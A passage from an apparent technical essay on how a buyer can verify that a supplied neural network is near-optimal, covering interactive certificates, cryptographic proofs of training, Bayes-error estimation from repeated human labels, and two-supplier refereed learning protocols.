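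The supplier can still vary its earlier messages and try again until the hash function gives numbers it likes. How much this helps depends on the number of stretches of the run that begin with fresh random numbers. Ngo and Kim call these "epochs", a word that in machine learning usually means passes through the training data. If the interactive protocol fails with probability γ, a supplier who tries t hash values can raise the bound on failure to

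C(t + r, r)·γ,

where r is the number of epochs and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. Take γ to be one in a trillion and t a million. With one epoch the bound is about one in a million, with two it is about 50 percent, and with three it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

A method has one epoch if it draws its starting weights at random and then proceeds deterministically, and 100,000 epochs if it draws new random numbers in each of 100,000 steps. Drawing all the numbers at the start would reduce the count to one, but the supplier would then know every later random choice while answering the queries, and the method would have to work even against someone with that knowledge.

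Minibatch training, the usual practice, also fits the scheme poorly. It estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, perhaps 1,000. If a derivative varies from example to example as much as a coin toss scored 0 or 1, its average over 1,000 examples is typically off by 0.016. Among a billion such averages, some would be off by about 0.1. A supplier who published the gradients from its actual training run would therefore fail a test with τ = 0.01. To pass, it would have to train again with far larger batches. The certificate would then cover a different method from the one companies use, and the result might differ too.

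### Near-optimality would take exponentially many queries

Ngo and Kim show that when H is rich, the verifier needs an enormous number of queries to recover the original goal by choosing an A that provably finds a near-optimal member of H. Their result covers all protocols in which the verifier learns about the distribution through statistical queries and reveals those queries to the supplier, even if the two exchange many messages.

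The proof first rearranges any such protocol with k queries so that the verifier checks all the answers at the end, on about log(k)/τ² samples. Mutreja and Shafer showed that verifying near-optimality for a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² samples. If τ is about as large as ε, log(k) must be at least on the order of √d, so k is at least 2^(c·√d) for some constant c > 0.

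For a million 16-bit weights, d may be as high as 16 million, which makes √d 4,000. If c were 1, the number of queries would have more than 1,200 digits. The argument doesn't determine c, and it allows for far fewer queries if each answer is much more precise than ε. Unlike the hardness results for learning halfspaces, it needs no unproven assumption. A certificate that takes only 100 trillion queries is still possible because it compares the model with what gradient descent achieves, without showing how close that is to the best network.

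### Proofs that a training run took place as stated

A supplier can also prove cryptographically that it carried out the training. It first publishes commitments, short strings that fix the training data and the weights without revealing them. It then proves that the stated algorithm, run on the committed data, produces the committed weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the buyer learns nothing else about the data or the weights. The buyer needs no samples, and checking is fast even if training took weeks.

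Producing the proof is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that general-purpose proof systems typically multiply the amount of computation by 1,000 or more, because they add heavy operations to every elementary step. At that rate, proving a month of training would occupy the same machines for more than 80 years. Anchuri and colleagues add that training can tolerate slower proofs than everyday use of a model because it happens rarely. But training is also harder to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as long-running and often randomized, with each step depending on the state left by the previous one.

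Specialized systems do better, but they remain far from the scale of today's models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published systems, and the largest network in that comparison with proofs of complete training steps is an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Kaizen, the system that produced those proofs, took 882 seconds per step, so 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. Checking a proof takes about an eighth of a second. Liang and colleagues say that proving full training takes a prohibitive amount of computation for transformers, and they prove only the finished model's loss on text that an auditor selects.

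Proofs about larger models cover fine-tuning an existing model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights. For the slowest of these models, one step on one training example took 249 seconds to prove on one graphics processor, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. Ten thousand such steps would take about three months if the supplier had to repeat both the proof and the commitments for each step. The verifier needed less than 4 seconds per step.

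*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on sequences of 2,048 tokens, depending on how many weights are added. At that rate, proving ten thousand steps would take two to four days. A laptop can check the proof for a whole run, which is about 4 megabytes, in a fifth of a second. Proving modest fine-tuning is therefore feasible, but the buyer still has to accept the original model, whose training nobody has proved.

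These proof systems also work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, whereas companies train networks with floating-point numbers, which computers round at every operation. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, note that existing systems therefore prove the result of a particular rounded computation and nothing directly about the exact one. They give the first efficient protocol in which both parties calculate approximately and the verifier still confirms that the output is close to the exact result. The precision their proof requires grows in proportion to the number of consecutive layers in the computation. A training run of 100,000 steps has at least 100,000 layers, so it would need numbers with 100,000 digits or more.

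A proof of training provides a reliable record of where the weights came from, which no test of the finished model can supply. The supplier can't later deny having used a particular dataset, or pass off another company's model as its own. The commitments also make further audits possible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that in a system called ZkAudit, an auditor can ask for the value of any function of the hidden data and weights, with a proof that the answer is correct. An auditor could ask how many scans came from patients over 70, or whether the data included a certain book. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this as a way to answer auditors without handing over private data.

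These audits can reveal only the data faults that someone thinks to check for and can express as a calculation. For example, an auditor can learn how many patients are over 70, but not whether the labels are right. Correct execution of the training method also doesn't guarantee a good result. If the supplier chose the random starting weights, it could train a hundred networks and deliver any of them with a valid proof.

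Ngo and Kim's certificate does connect the run to the buyer's distribution, and a cryptographic proof could in principle save the buyer from doing the replay. Mutreja and Shafer note that standard techniques can shift most of a verifier's computation to the supplier. For the network with a billion weights, the supplier would have to prove 32 billion gradient computations on the buyer's sample. If proving a computation takes 1,000 times as much work as doing it, the proof would take about 320,000 times the work of an ordinary training run.

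## Measuring the error that no image classifier can avoid

The Bayes error L* is the lowest loss that any function could achieve on the distribution D. It is a harder standard than the best network in a class, but for some tasks a buyer can measure it without searching through any networks. It is above zero when the input does not determine the label. Suppose 90 percent of people who look at a certain blurred photograph call it a cat, 10 percent call it a dog, and the label comes from a randomly chosen person. A classifier that answers "cat" is then wrong about this photograph 10 percent of the time, and no classifier can do better.

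In general, let c(x) be the probability that the input x has the label 1. The best answer is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min(c(x), 1 − c(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this over D:

L* = E[min(c(x), 1 − c(x))].

L* is the lowest error any function can achieve, so L* ≤ L(H) for every class H. A delivered model that satisfies L(h) ≤ L* + ε therefore also satisfies L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. This argument doesn't depend on the number of weights, the VC dimension or the training method. The error count for nearly perfect models used the same reasoning, with zero as the lower bound on L*.

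A large gap between L(h) and L* proves nothing against the model, because the gap has two parts:

L(h) − L* = (L(h) − L(H)) + (L(H) − L*).

The first part is the gap between the model's error and the lowest error in its class, and the second is the gap between that lowest error and L*. If a network errs on 15 percent of inputs and L* is 1 percent, the 14-point difference could belong entirely to either part. A test based on L* is sound for every class, but it is complete only for classes that come close to L*, because an honest supplier who delivers the best network in a weak class will fail it.

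### Why one label per input is not enough

A buyer with 10,000 different photographs, each labelled once, cannot tell whether a second person would have chosen the same labels. With the coin-toss labels described earlier, the data would look the same whether L* was 0 or 1/2.

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation*, proved that no method can estimate L* from such data at a guaranteed rate. Some methods converge to L* for every distribution. But for any method and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method's average error exceeds that rate again and again as the sample grows. A buyer therefore can't tell from the sample size alone how far off the estimate is.

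The problem is similar for numerical labels, where the counterpart of L* is the smallest possible mean squared error. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, note that no estimate converges rapidly for all distributions. They study two estimators under the assumption that the expected label changes only gradually with the input. Under that assumption, the label of a very similar input can substitute for a second label for the same input. This helps little with photographs, which have thousands of pixels and few near neighbours.

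It is also hard to test how well an estimator works in practice, because the true Bayes error of real data is normally unknown. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that researchers had usually compared estimators on synthetic data, where they knew the distribution.

### A test with two labels

The buyer can get around the obstacle by having two people label every input independently. If m = min(c(x), 1 − c(x)) is the probability of the less likely label for an input x, the two labels differ with probability 2m(1 − m). The share of all inputs on which the two people disagree, R, is therefore the average of 2m(1 − m), while L* is the average of m.

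Since m is at most 1/2, the factor 2(1 − m) is at least 1, and the chance of disagreement on each input is at least m. This gives L* ≤ R. For a bound in the other direction, note that the curve 2m(1 − m) bends downwards, so its average can't exceed its value at the average of m (Jensen's inequality). Hence R ≤ 2L*(1 − L*), and solving for L* gives

(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ L* ≤ R.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the same inequality in 1967 for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known example. With enough data, that example is nearly identical to the input.

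If the labellers disagree on 10 percent of inputs, then L*, the lowest loss that a function of any size can achieve, is at least 5.3 percent. A network with a loss of 6 percent is therefore within about 0.7 percentage points of the best possible. The buyer can check this without the supplier's help and without looking inside the network.

With 10,000 inputs, a measured disagreement rate of 10 percent typically has a sampling error of 0.3 points. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at least 9.5 percent, so L* is at least 5.0 percent. At ten seconds per label, the 20,000 labels take about 56 hours. The buyer must also allow for sampling error in the network's own loss, but neither error grows with the number of weights.

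This does not contradict the lower bound of √d/ε² samples, which applies to a verifier who cannot ask again about an input it has already seen. In the example with 200 million points, 25 million samples gave only about 1.6 million pairs that shared a point. A buyer who can order second labels gets as many pairs by having about 1.6 million inputs labelled twice, however large d is. Second labels also avoid the difficulty of refutation, the task of showing that labels are pure noise. If coin tosses decide the labels, two labellers disagree half the time, and that rate of disagreement implies that L* is 1/2.

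The test is more precise for some distributions than for others. A disagreement rate of 10 percent can arise because every input is slightly ambiguous, with m = 5.3 percent throughout. It can also arise because 80 percent of inputs are perfectly clear and people guess on the other 20 percent. In that case L*, the loss of an optimal network, is 10 percent, but the test would show only that such a network is within 4.7 points of the best. The lower bound is always at least half of L*, the same factor of 2 as in the certificates of loss for a single threshold.

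More labels can distinguish these situations. Suppose two more people label the inputs on which the first two disagreed. The new pair will disagree on 10 percent of these inputs if all inputs are equally ambiguous, and on 50 percent if the original disagreements came from guessing.

### What the test assumes about the labellers

The most important assumption is that both labels come from the same source as the labels used to measure the network's loss. Suppose a laboratory test always correctly shows whether a machine part is defective, so that L* could be zero. Two hurried inspectors, each wrong 5.3 percent of the time, disagree on about 10 percent of parts. If the buyer measures the network against the laboratory's results but takes R from the inspectors, a network with a loss of 6 percent will look nearly optimal even though a perfect one may exist. A supplier with a mediocre network would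 gain from such careless labelling, so the buyer should choose the labellers. One safe arrangement is to draw two people at random from the same pool for each input and score the network against one of them.

The independence of the labellers matters less. If they tend to make the same choices, for example because they followed the same instructions on doubtful cases, they disagree less often, and the lower bound is weaker but still true. If they tend to make different choices, the formula can overstate L*, but a simpler bound holds without independence. Wherever two labels differ, any classifier's answer is wrong according to at least one of them, so its average loss against the two labellers is at least R/2, or 5 percent in the example. This argument also works for any number of classes.

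Many labels cannot be repeated because they record something that happened once, such as whether a patient's tumour returned. Two clerks who read the same medical record will give the same answer, so R is close to zero and the bound is useless, even though the scan may leave the outcome very uncertain. Asking two doctors to predict the outcome would measure disagreement between doctors, which is a different quantity. The test could apply if the million-dollar model had to reproduce radiologists' judgements instead. For its loss of 20 percent to be within 1 point of the lower bound, two radiologists would have to disagree on about 31 percent of scans.

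### Estimates from many labellers

The buyer can estimate L* directly if someone supplies a probability c, known as a soft label, for each input instead of two labels. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) average min(c, 1 − c) over n such inputs. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is off by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, that is 0.7 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the inputs themselves, so a hospital could run it on its doctors' stated probabilities without storing any scans.

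Exact soft labels are rare, so researchers usually substitute the share of labellers who chose label 1. With two labellers, this share is 1/2 when they disagree and 0 or 1 when they agree, so the estimate is exactly R/2. With more labellers, the estimate rises towards L* and on average never exceeds it. When people are evenly split on an input, the less popular label among 50 labellers gets about 44 percent of the votes on average, rather than the true 50 percent. The error is negligible for clear inputs.

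Ishida and colleagues prove a general guarantee that is much weaker than this. For 10,000 inputs with 50 labels each, it allows a bias of about 41 percentage points in a quantity that can't exceed 50 percent. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the bias can shrink much faster as labellers are added, depending on how well separated the two classes are.

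Ishida and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Another group's dataset, CIFAR-10H, has around 50 human labels for each test image. Ishida and colleagues grouped the ten classes into two in four ways, such as animals against artifacts, and compared the estimated L* with the errors of four networks. The best network, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error than the estimated L* in all four cases, which is impossible if both figures describe the same distribution.

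They first suspected that the network's error was too low because researchers had tuned their methods to a well-known test set, but differences in labelling explain it better. The error rose on a version of the test set without images duplicated from the training data, and rose more on a fresh set of images, but it stayed below the estimate on both. The makers of CIFAR-10 found images by searching for a word, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then had people remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes, which is harder and produces more disagreement.

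When Ishida and colleagues scored the networks against labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, the Vision Transformer's error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated L*. The network is therefore close to optimal at predicting what a CIFAR-10H labeller would answer. The estimate is not a lower bound on error against the original labels, and a buyer who used it as one would have accepted networks with more error than one that already existed.

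A second experiment avoided this mismatch. Ishida and colleagues collected several labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and divided the pictures into upper-body garments and everything else. A ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, had an error of 3.85 percent against labels drawn from those collected, and the estimated L* was 3.48 percent. Even allowing for the reported uncertainty in both numbers, no function could have an error more than roughly half a percentage point lower than the network's. No result here comes closer to confirming that a real neural network is near-optimal at a task with substantial unavoidable error.

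### Probabilities that are calibrated but uninformative

It would take less work to get the probabilities from a model, or from scores that experts already give. But Ushio and colleagues show that these probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of L* even if they are perfectly calibrated. Calibration requires only that, among inputs given a probability of 70 percent, 70 percent have the label 1.

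For example, if half of all photographs show cats, a forecaster who always says "50 percent cat" is perfectly calibrated, and the estimate of L* is 50 percent, even though the true value may be zero. Calibrated probabilities that leave out information in the input always push the estimate up. This is dangerous for a buyer, because a lower bound that is too high lets a mediocre network pass.

For the same reason, a supplier can't use the network's own confidence as evidence that it is near-optimal. If a calibrated network outputs the label it considers more likely, its loss equals the average probability it assigns to the other label. A Bayes error estimated from those probabilities therefore equals the network's loss, so every calibrated network appears optimal.

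Ushio and colleagues correct distorted soft labels with isotonic calibration, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from the reported scores to the observed labels. They prove that this leads to a consistent estimate of L* under a weaker assumption than earlier work needed. Calibration can fix scores that are too extreme or too moderate, as long as they rank the inputs in the right order, but it can't distinguish inputs that received the same score, as with the forecaster who always says 50 percent.

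Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for predicting which papers the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts. They converted reviewers' scores into calibrated probabilities of acceptance and obtained an error between 6.8 and 9.6 percent for the years 2017 to 2023. They assume that the final decision is in effect a coin toss whose bias depends on the average score. If the decision-makers also rely on the text of the paper or the reviewers' arguments, a predictor that used these could have a lower error than the estimate.

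### Particle jets, where researchers built a task with a known optimum

We can also learn how far networks fall short of L* by generating the data from known probabilities. Geuskens, Gite and colleagues did this for a particle physics problem in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024). A jet is a spray of particles from a high-energy collision, and a tagger is a classifier that predicts what produced the jet, here either a top quark or the much more common lighter quarks and gluons.

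Geuskens and colleagues trained one transformer on 10 million simulated top-quark jets and another on 10 million ordinary jets. Each transformer generates new jets one particle at a time and gives the exact probability of every jet it generates. The best possible classifier for these artificial jets is therefore known. It compares the two probabilities, and a classical result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson shows that no other rule does better. The researchers then trained a range of leading taggers on 10 million artificial jets of each type. When the cut-off was set to catch half the top-quark jets, the best taggers mistook about one ordinary jet in 550 for a top-quark jet, compared with one in 3,300 for the optimal rule.

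More data would probably not have closed this gap, since going from 1 million to 10 million jets per type improved one tagger only slightly. That tagger matched the optimum on jets cut down to their first one or two particles and began to fall behind after about five. Training did not produce a network that matched the optimum on full jets, although such a network exists. The optimal rule consists of two transformers and a comparison, so a somewhat larger network could contain both transformers and apply the rule exactly.

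These results hold for the artificial jets, but whether they carry over to the original ones is disputed. In *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gap with an improved transformer and found it even larger. They then used a different kind of generator, which treats a jet as a cloud of particles with continuous positions, and found that the optimum was within a factor of two of the best tagger.

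To decide between the two pictures, Pang and colleagues trained their transformer on jets from the second generator, for which they could calculate the true optimum. The transformer's probabilities made the two types look much easier to separate than they are. Pang and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a generator partly memorizes its training jets, because the exaggeration was greater for transformers trained on fewer jets.

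Small errors in a generator can have a large effect on the optimal error rate when two classes are already easy to separate. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped clouds of points in ten dimensions, one for signal and one for background, whose centres they move slightly apart. A classifier can barely tell the moved clouds from the originals. But when the threshold is set to catch half the signal, the share of background that the optimal rule lets through falls from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 13,500.

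Neither generator establishes the limit for the original jets. A classifier could distinguish the second generator's jets from the originals moderately well, and Pang and colleagues accept that the generator may have blurred real differences between the two types. That would make the estimate of L* too high and existing taggers look better than they are. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) return to the transformer method and find a much smaller gap for jets from three other kinds of particle, with almost no gap in some cases. Unlike the first study, which Reyes-González also worked on, this one is not meant to give a definitive value for the limit. A buyer who estimates L* from a generative model would face the same problem, because the estimate would depend on a second network whose quality is as hard to establish as that of the first.

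### The entropy of text

The usual loss for language models is log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, rather than the share of wrong answers. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent. The counterpart of the Bayes error is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation.

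Nobody knows this entropy. Long passages rarely recur with different continuations, so a body of text gives one label per input. People could write second continuations, but these, like the CIFAR-10H labels, would come from a different source than the originals.

Researchers instead train models with increasing amounts of computation C, fit a curve such as E + A/C^b to their losses, and estimate the entropy as E, the level at which the curve flattens out. Small errors in the data can change E a lot. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, have losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The second drop is 80 percent of the first, which gives an E of 1.50. If the last loss were 2.15, E would be 1.70. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E at 1.69 in 2022, and a later group that reanalysed their data estimated it at about 1.82.

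Even a perfect fit would describe only one way of building and training models. If that method's loss can get arbitrarily close to E, the entropy is at most E, but a better method might achieve a lower loss. The fitted E is therefore an upper limit on the entropy, while the buyer needs a lower limit.

OpenAI's figures show that an apparent plateau can be misleading. Pachocki (2026) published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

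Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, a later model reached about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further important capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Anyone who mistook the plateau in loss for the entropy of the code would have called GPT-4 nearly optimal, when its loss was at least 0.15 above that entropy.

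The chart plots loss against time, so it does not directly test fitted scaling curves. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying the accumulated research. If so, a curve fitted to computation might have predicted much of the fall in loss.

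The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz mentions that the set of held-out code is small and that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a new division produces 10 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01 for the same predictions. Losses from different developers, and any floors fitted to them, can be compared only after correcting for such differences.

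In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. So even if we knew the exact entropy of text, we could not tell from it how close the finished assistant is to the best possible one.

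Without a fitted curve, the only certain lower limit on the entropy of OpenAI's code is zero, and the upper limit is the lowest loss any model has reached. This range is too wide to show that a model with a loss of 0.76 is near-optimal. A buyer who wants a language model for a narrower job, such as deciding which customer emails are complaints, can get a more useful lower limit by having two employees label the same emails. The rate at which they disagree gives a lower limit on the error of any model, however large.

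## Choosing between the models of two competing suppliers

A buyer who can't confirm that a network is near-optimal may still be able to refute the claim with a single better network. Suppose a supplier delivers a network with a loss of 15 percent and claims that it is within 1 percentage point of the best for its architecture. If a rival offers a network with the same architecture and a loss of 12 percent, the claim is false. The buyer can check this by running both networks on 10,000 fresh labelled examples, which typically measures the 3-point gap to within about half a point. It doesn't matter how the rival found the weights or how much data it used, because L(H) is the lowest loss over all settings of the weights.

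Beating rivals never proves that a network is near-optimal, because nearly all settings of the weights remain untried. A buyer could still publish the task and offer a prize for a network of the same architecture that beats the delivered one by more than the tolerance. If someone wins, the buyer has disproved the supplier's claim and found a better network. The buyer has to keep the test examples secret and retest the winner on new ones, because some of many entries will score well by luck. If 1,000 rivals enter networks that all have a true loss of 15 percent and make independent errors, the luckiest will show a loss of about 13.8 percent on a test of 10,000 examples.

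If nobody wins the prize, the buyer's conclusion depends on how likely the rivals were to find a better network if one existed. Suppose the buyer initially thinks a better network is as likely as not. If rivals would find it 80 percent of the time, their failure lowers the probability that it exists to 17 percent. If they would find it only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 percent. The buyer has no good way to estimate the rivals' chance of success, since finding the best network can be computationally infeasible. With the networks that Qian builds from a secret key, no efficient rival could win the prize, although a perfect network exists. A challenge without a winner still shows that nobody who took part could supply anything better, which may be all a buyer needs to know before paying.

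### Comparing two models where they disagree

To find out which of two models is better, the buyer only needs labels for inputs on which they give different answers. On all other inputs they are both right or both wrong, so these don't affect the difference between their losses. When there are only two possible labels, exactly one model is right on each disagreement. Let s be the share of inputs on which models h₀ and h₁ disagree, and q the share of those on which h₀ is right. Then

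L(h₁) − L(h₀) = s·(2q − 1).

For example, suppose a hospital runs two networks on 100,000 unlabelled scans and they disagree on 4,000, so the disagreement rate s is 4 percent. Doctors label 400 of those 4,000, chosen at random. The first network is right on 280 and the second on 120, so q, the first network's share, is 70 percent. The second network's loss is therefore higher by 0.04 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 1.6 percentage points, with a typical sampling error of 0.2 points. If the two networks have the same architecture, the second is almost certainly not within 1 point of the best network with that architecture. If the doctors had instead labelled scans chosen at random from the full set, they would have needed to label about 10,000 to find 400 disagreements.

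The comparison gives only the difference between the losses. They could be 2 and 3.6 percent, or 30 and 31.6 percent.

The method also works for very accurate models, if the buyer can find the disagreements. Suppose the two losses are 2 and 3 in a million. The models then disagree on at most 5 inputs in a million, and the better one is wrong on at most 40 percent of those. In general, if one loss is more than 1 + ε times the other, the better model is wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the disagreements. The buyer needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, however small the losses are. But at 5 disagreements per million inputs, the buyer would have to run both models on about 80 million inputs to find 400 disagreements.

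### Two suppliers, one of them honest

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how two competing suppliers can find these rare disagreements for the verifier. In its example, a researcher is choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. The researcher can specify which proteins matter and how much. But finding a single correct answer may require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with cryo-electron microscopy.

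In refereed learning, at least one supplier follows the protocol, but the verifier doesn't know which. The other may do anything. With high probability, the verifier chooses a model h for which

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε)·min(L(h₀), L(h₁)).

The honest supplier's model may be the worse of the two. The verifier itself has to establish the correct answer for at most one input. Canetti and colleagues point out that a comparable guarantee with a single supplier would require the correct answer for almost every possible input.

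One experiment is enough because the verifier puts every question to both suppliers. If they agree, the answer is right, since one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the researcher does the experiment, finds out which supplier lied, and relies on the other from then on.

The suppliers have to do the remaining experiments. For ε = 0.5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the protocol's formula gives about 1,200 test inputs, and each supplier must find the correct answer for all of them. As in the single-supplier protocol that compares labels, the answers must be reproducible, or the researcher may wrongly conclude that an honest supplier lied.

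The verifier can't let the suppliers choose the test inputs, because a dishonest supplier would pick those on which its own model does well. Canetti and colleagues use a random number instead. They arrange all the inputs on which the models disagree in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, giving each input a stretch proportional to its probability. The verifier picks a random point, and the suppliers name the input at that point. To check their answer, the verifier needs the total probability of all the inputs before it, but there may be far too many to add up.

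The suppliers can check each other's sums. One supplier states the total and separate totals for the inputs that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. If the total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong. The rival points to a wrong part, the first supplier splits it again, and they repeat this until a single input remains, which takes 100 rounds for 100-bit inputs. The verifier can check the supplier's figure for that input by running both models on it and looking up its probability. If the original total is false, an honest rival can always choose parts that lead to an input with a false figure. If the first supplier is honest, its final figure is correct whichever parts the rival chooses. The two suppliers then swap roles.

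The factor 1 + ε applies when an answer is either right or wrong. If the loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, as it might for the positions of atoms in a protein, the factor is 3 + ε. The protocol then favours inputs on which the two predictions are far apart, since at least one of them must be far from the truth.

If both suppliers tell the same lie, the verifier won't notice, so two firms with a common owner would be a poor choice. Canetti and colleagues observe that protocols with two suppliers often seem to work even when both are self-interested, as long as their goals are opposed. Competing parties already use a related protocol commercially to check delegated computations. If the verifier can't assume that any supplier is honest, extra suppliers may not help at all. For example, they do not reduce the number of samples a verifier needs to confirm that a distribution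 is uniform (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, *Verification of Statistical Properties*, 2026).

The verifier ends up with roughly the better of the two models, but both may be poor. If the verifier could rely on one supplier to deliver a near-optimal network, choosing the better model would give it a near-optimal one without needing a lower bound on L(H). But this assumes that one of the delivered networks is near-optimal, which is what the verifier wanted to confirm.

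### What the protocol demands

The verifier must be able to look up the probability of any input. This is possible when a researcher assigns weights to a list of proteins, but a hospital can't state the probability of a particular scan. Canetti and colleagues prove that the protocol needs this information, and that the verifier must also be able to ask for the correct answer to an input of its choice.

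Random labelled examples aren't enough. Suppose two models differ on only one input, which occurs with probability η, and one of the models is always right. A dishonest supplier can act exactly as an honest one would if the other model were always right. The verifier can't tell which supplier is lying until that input turns up, which takes on the order of 1/η examples, or about a million if η is one in a million.

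The honest supplier has to find the inputs on which the models disagree, which in general takes exponential time. For example, each model might answer 1 on a different 100-bit input and 0 on all the others. A supplier who can only run the models may have to try a large share of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs to find a difference.

Reading the models' code doesn't remove the difficulty. Canetti and colleagues show that an efficient protocol could be used to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given list of conditions on three variables each. From such a list, they construct two models. The first outputs 1 if all the conditions hold and the first variable is true, and the second outputs 1 if all the conditions hold and the first variable is false. A coin toss decides which model supplies the correct answers. If some choice of values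 satisfies the list, the models differ, and the protocol identifies the correct one at least two-thirds of the time. If no choice does, both models always output 0, and the protocol picks the correct one only half the time. Repeating the procedure therefore shows whether the list can be satisfied. Few researchers expect 3-SAT to have an efficient algorithm. Neural networks can compute both models, so the result applies to them too.

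The suppliers can be efficient if each model depends on only a few input bits and they know which ones. With 10 bits per model, they have to try about a million combinations.

A version that allows some additive error is more practical for networks. The verifier accepts a model with

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε)·min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η.

The verifier draws inputs at random, runs both models on them, and asks the suppliers to label some of those on which the models disagree. If there are too few disagreements, the models' losses probably differ by less than η, and either model is acceptable. The verifier needs on the order of (1 + 1/ε²)/η unlabelled inputs, and each supplier labels on the order of 1 + 1/ε² of them. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, that is about 100,000 inputs and 100 labels from each supplier, ignoring constants. The verifier and both suppliers run in polynomial time, and none of them needs to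 know the probability of a scan. The verifier still settles at most one dispute itself.

The additive error weakens competition between suppliers of very accurate models. Canetti and colleagues note that a supplier gains nothing by reducing its model's loss below η if the verifier can't detect the improvement. With a purely multiplicative guarantee, a supplier that can reach zero loss has a reason to do so.

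### Later models of the same size

Each new language model is in effect an entry in an open challenge to beat older models of the same size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured progress across 29 open models. They trained a series of small reference models, fitted curves relating size to test scores, and used the curves to calculate how large a reference model would need to be to match a given model's scores. A model's "capability density" is that size divided by its actual size, so a model with 4 billion weights and a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion.

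The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some models from 2024 reached about 3. One model with 2.4 billion weights matched another with 7 billion released four months earlier. In a later analysis of 51 models released up to April 2025, the doubling time was 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

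Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains largely to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. The older model's supplier may therefore have done as well as anyone could with the data available at the time, though that wouldn't make the model near-optimal.

A change of architecture matters more. Two networks can each have 8 billion weights but arrange them differently, and then the newer one doesn't belong to the older one's class. The test scores may also mislead, because a model trained on the test questions may do worse on new ones. Xiao and colleagues warn that some training data contain test questions and that some developers tune their models to popular tests.

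Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison, since it changes a network's weights and usually leaves its architecture alone. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 sets of test results in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. In difficult mathematics and in following instructions, models without fine-tuning scored far below the best fine-tuned models with a similar amount of initial training, but on a test of knowledge they came close to the best. If a fine-tuned model clearly beats the network it started from on a task, the original weights were not near-optimal for that task. The supplier of the original network probably never claimed that they were, since initial training teaches a model to predict text.

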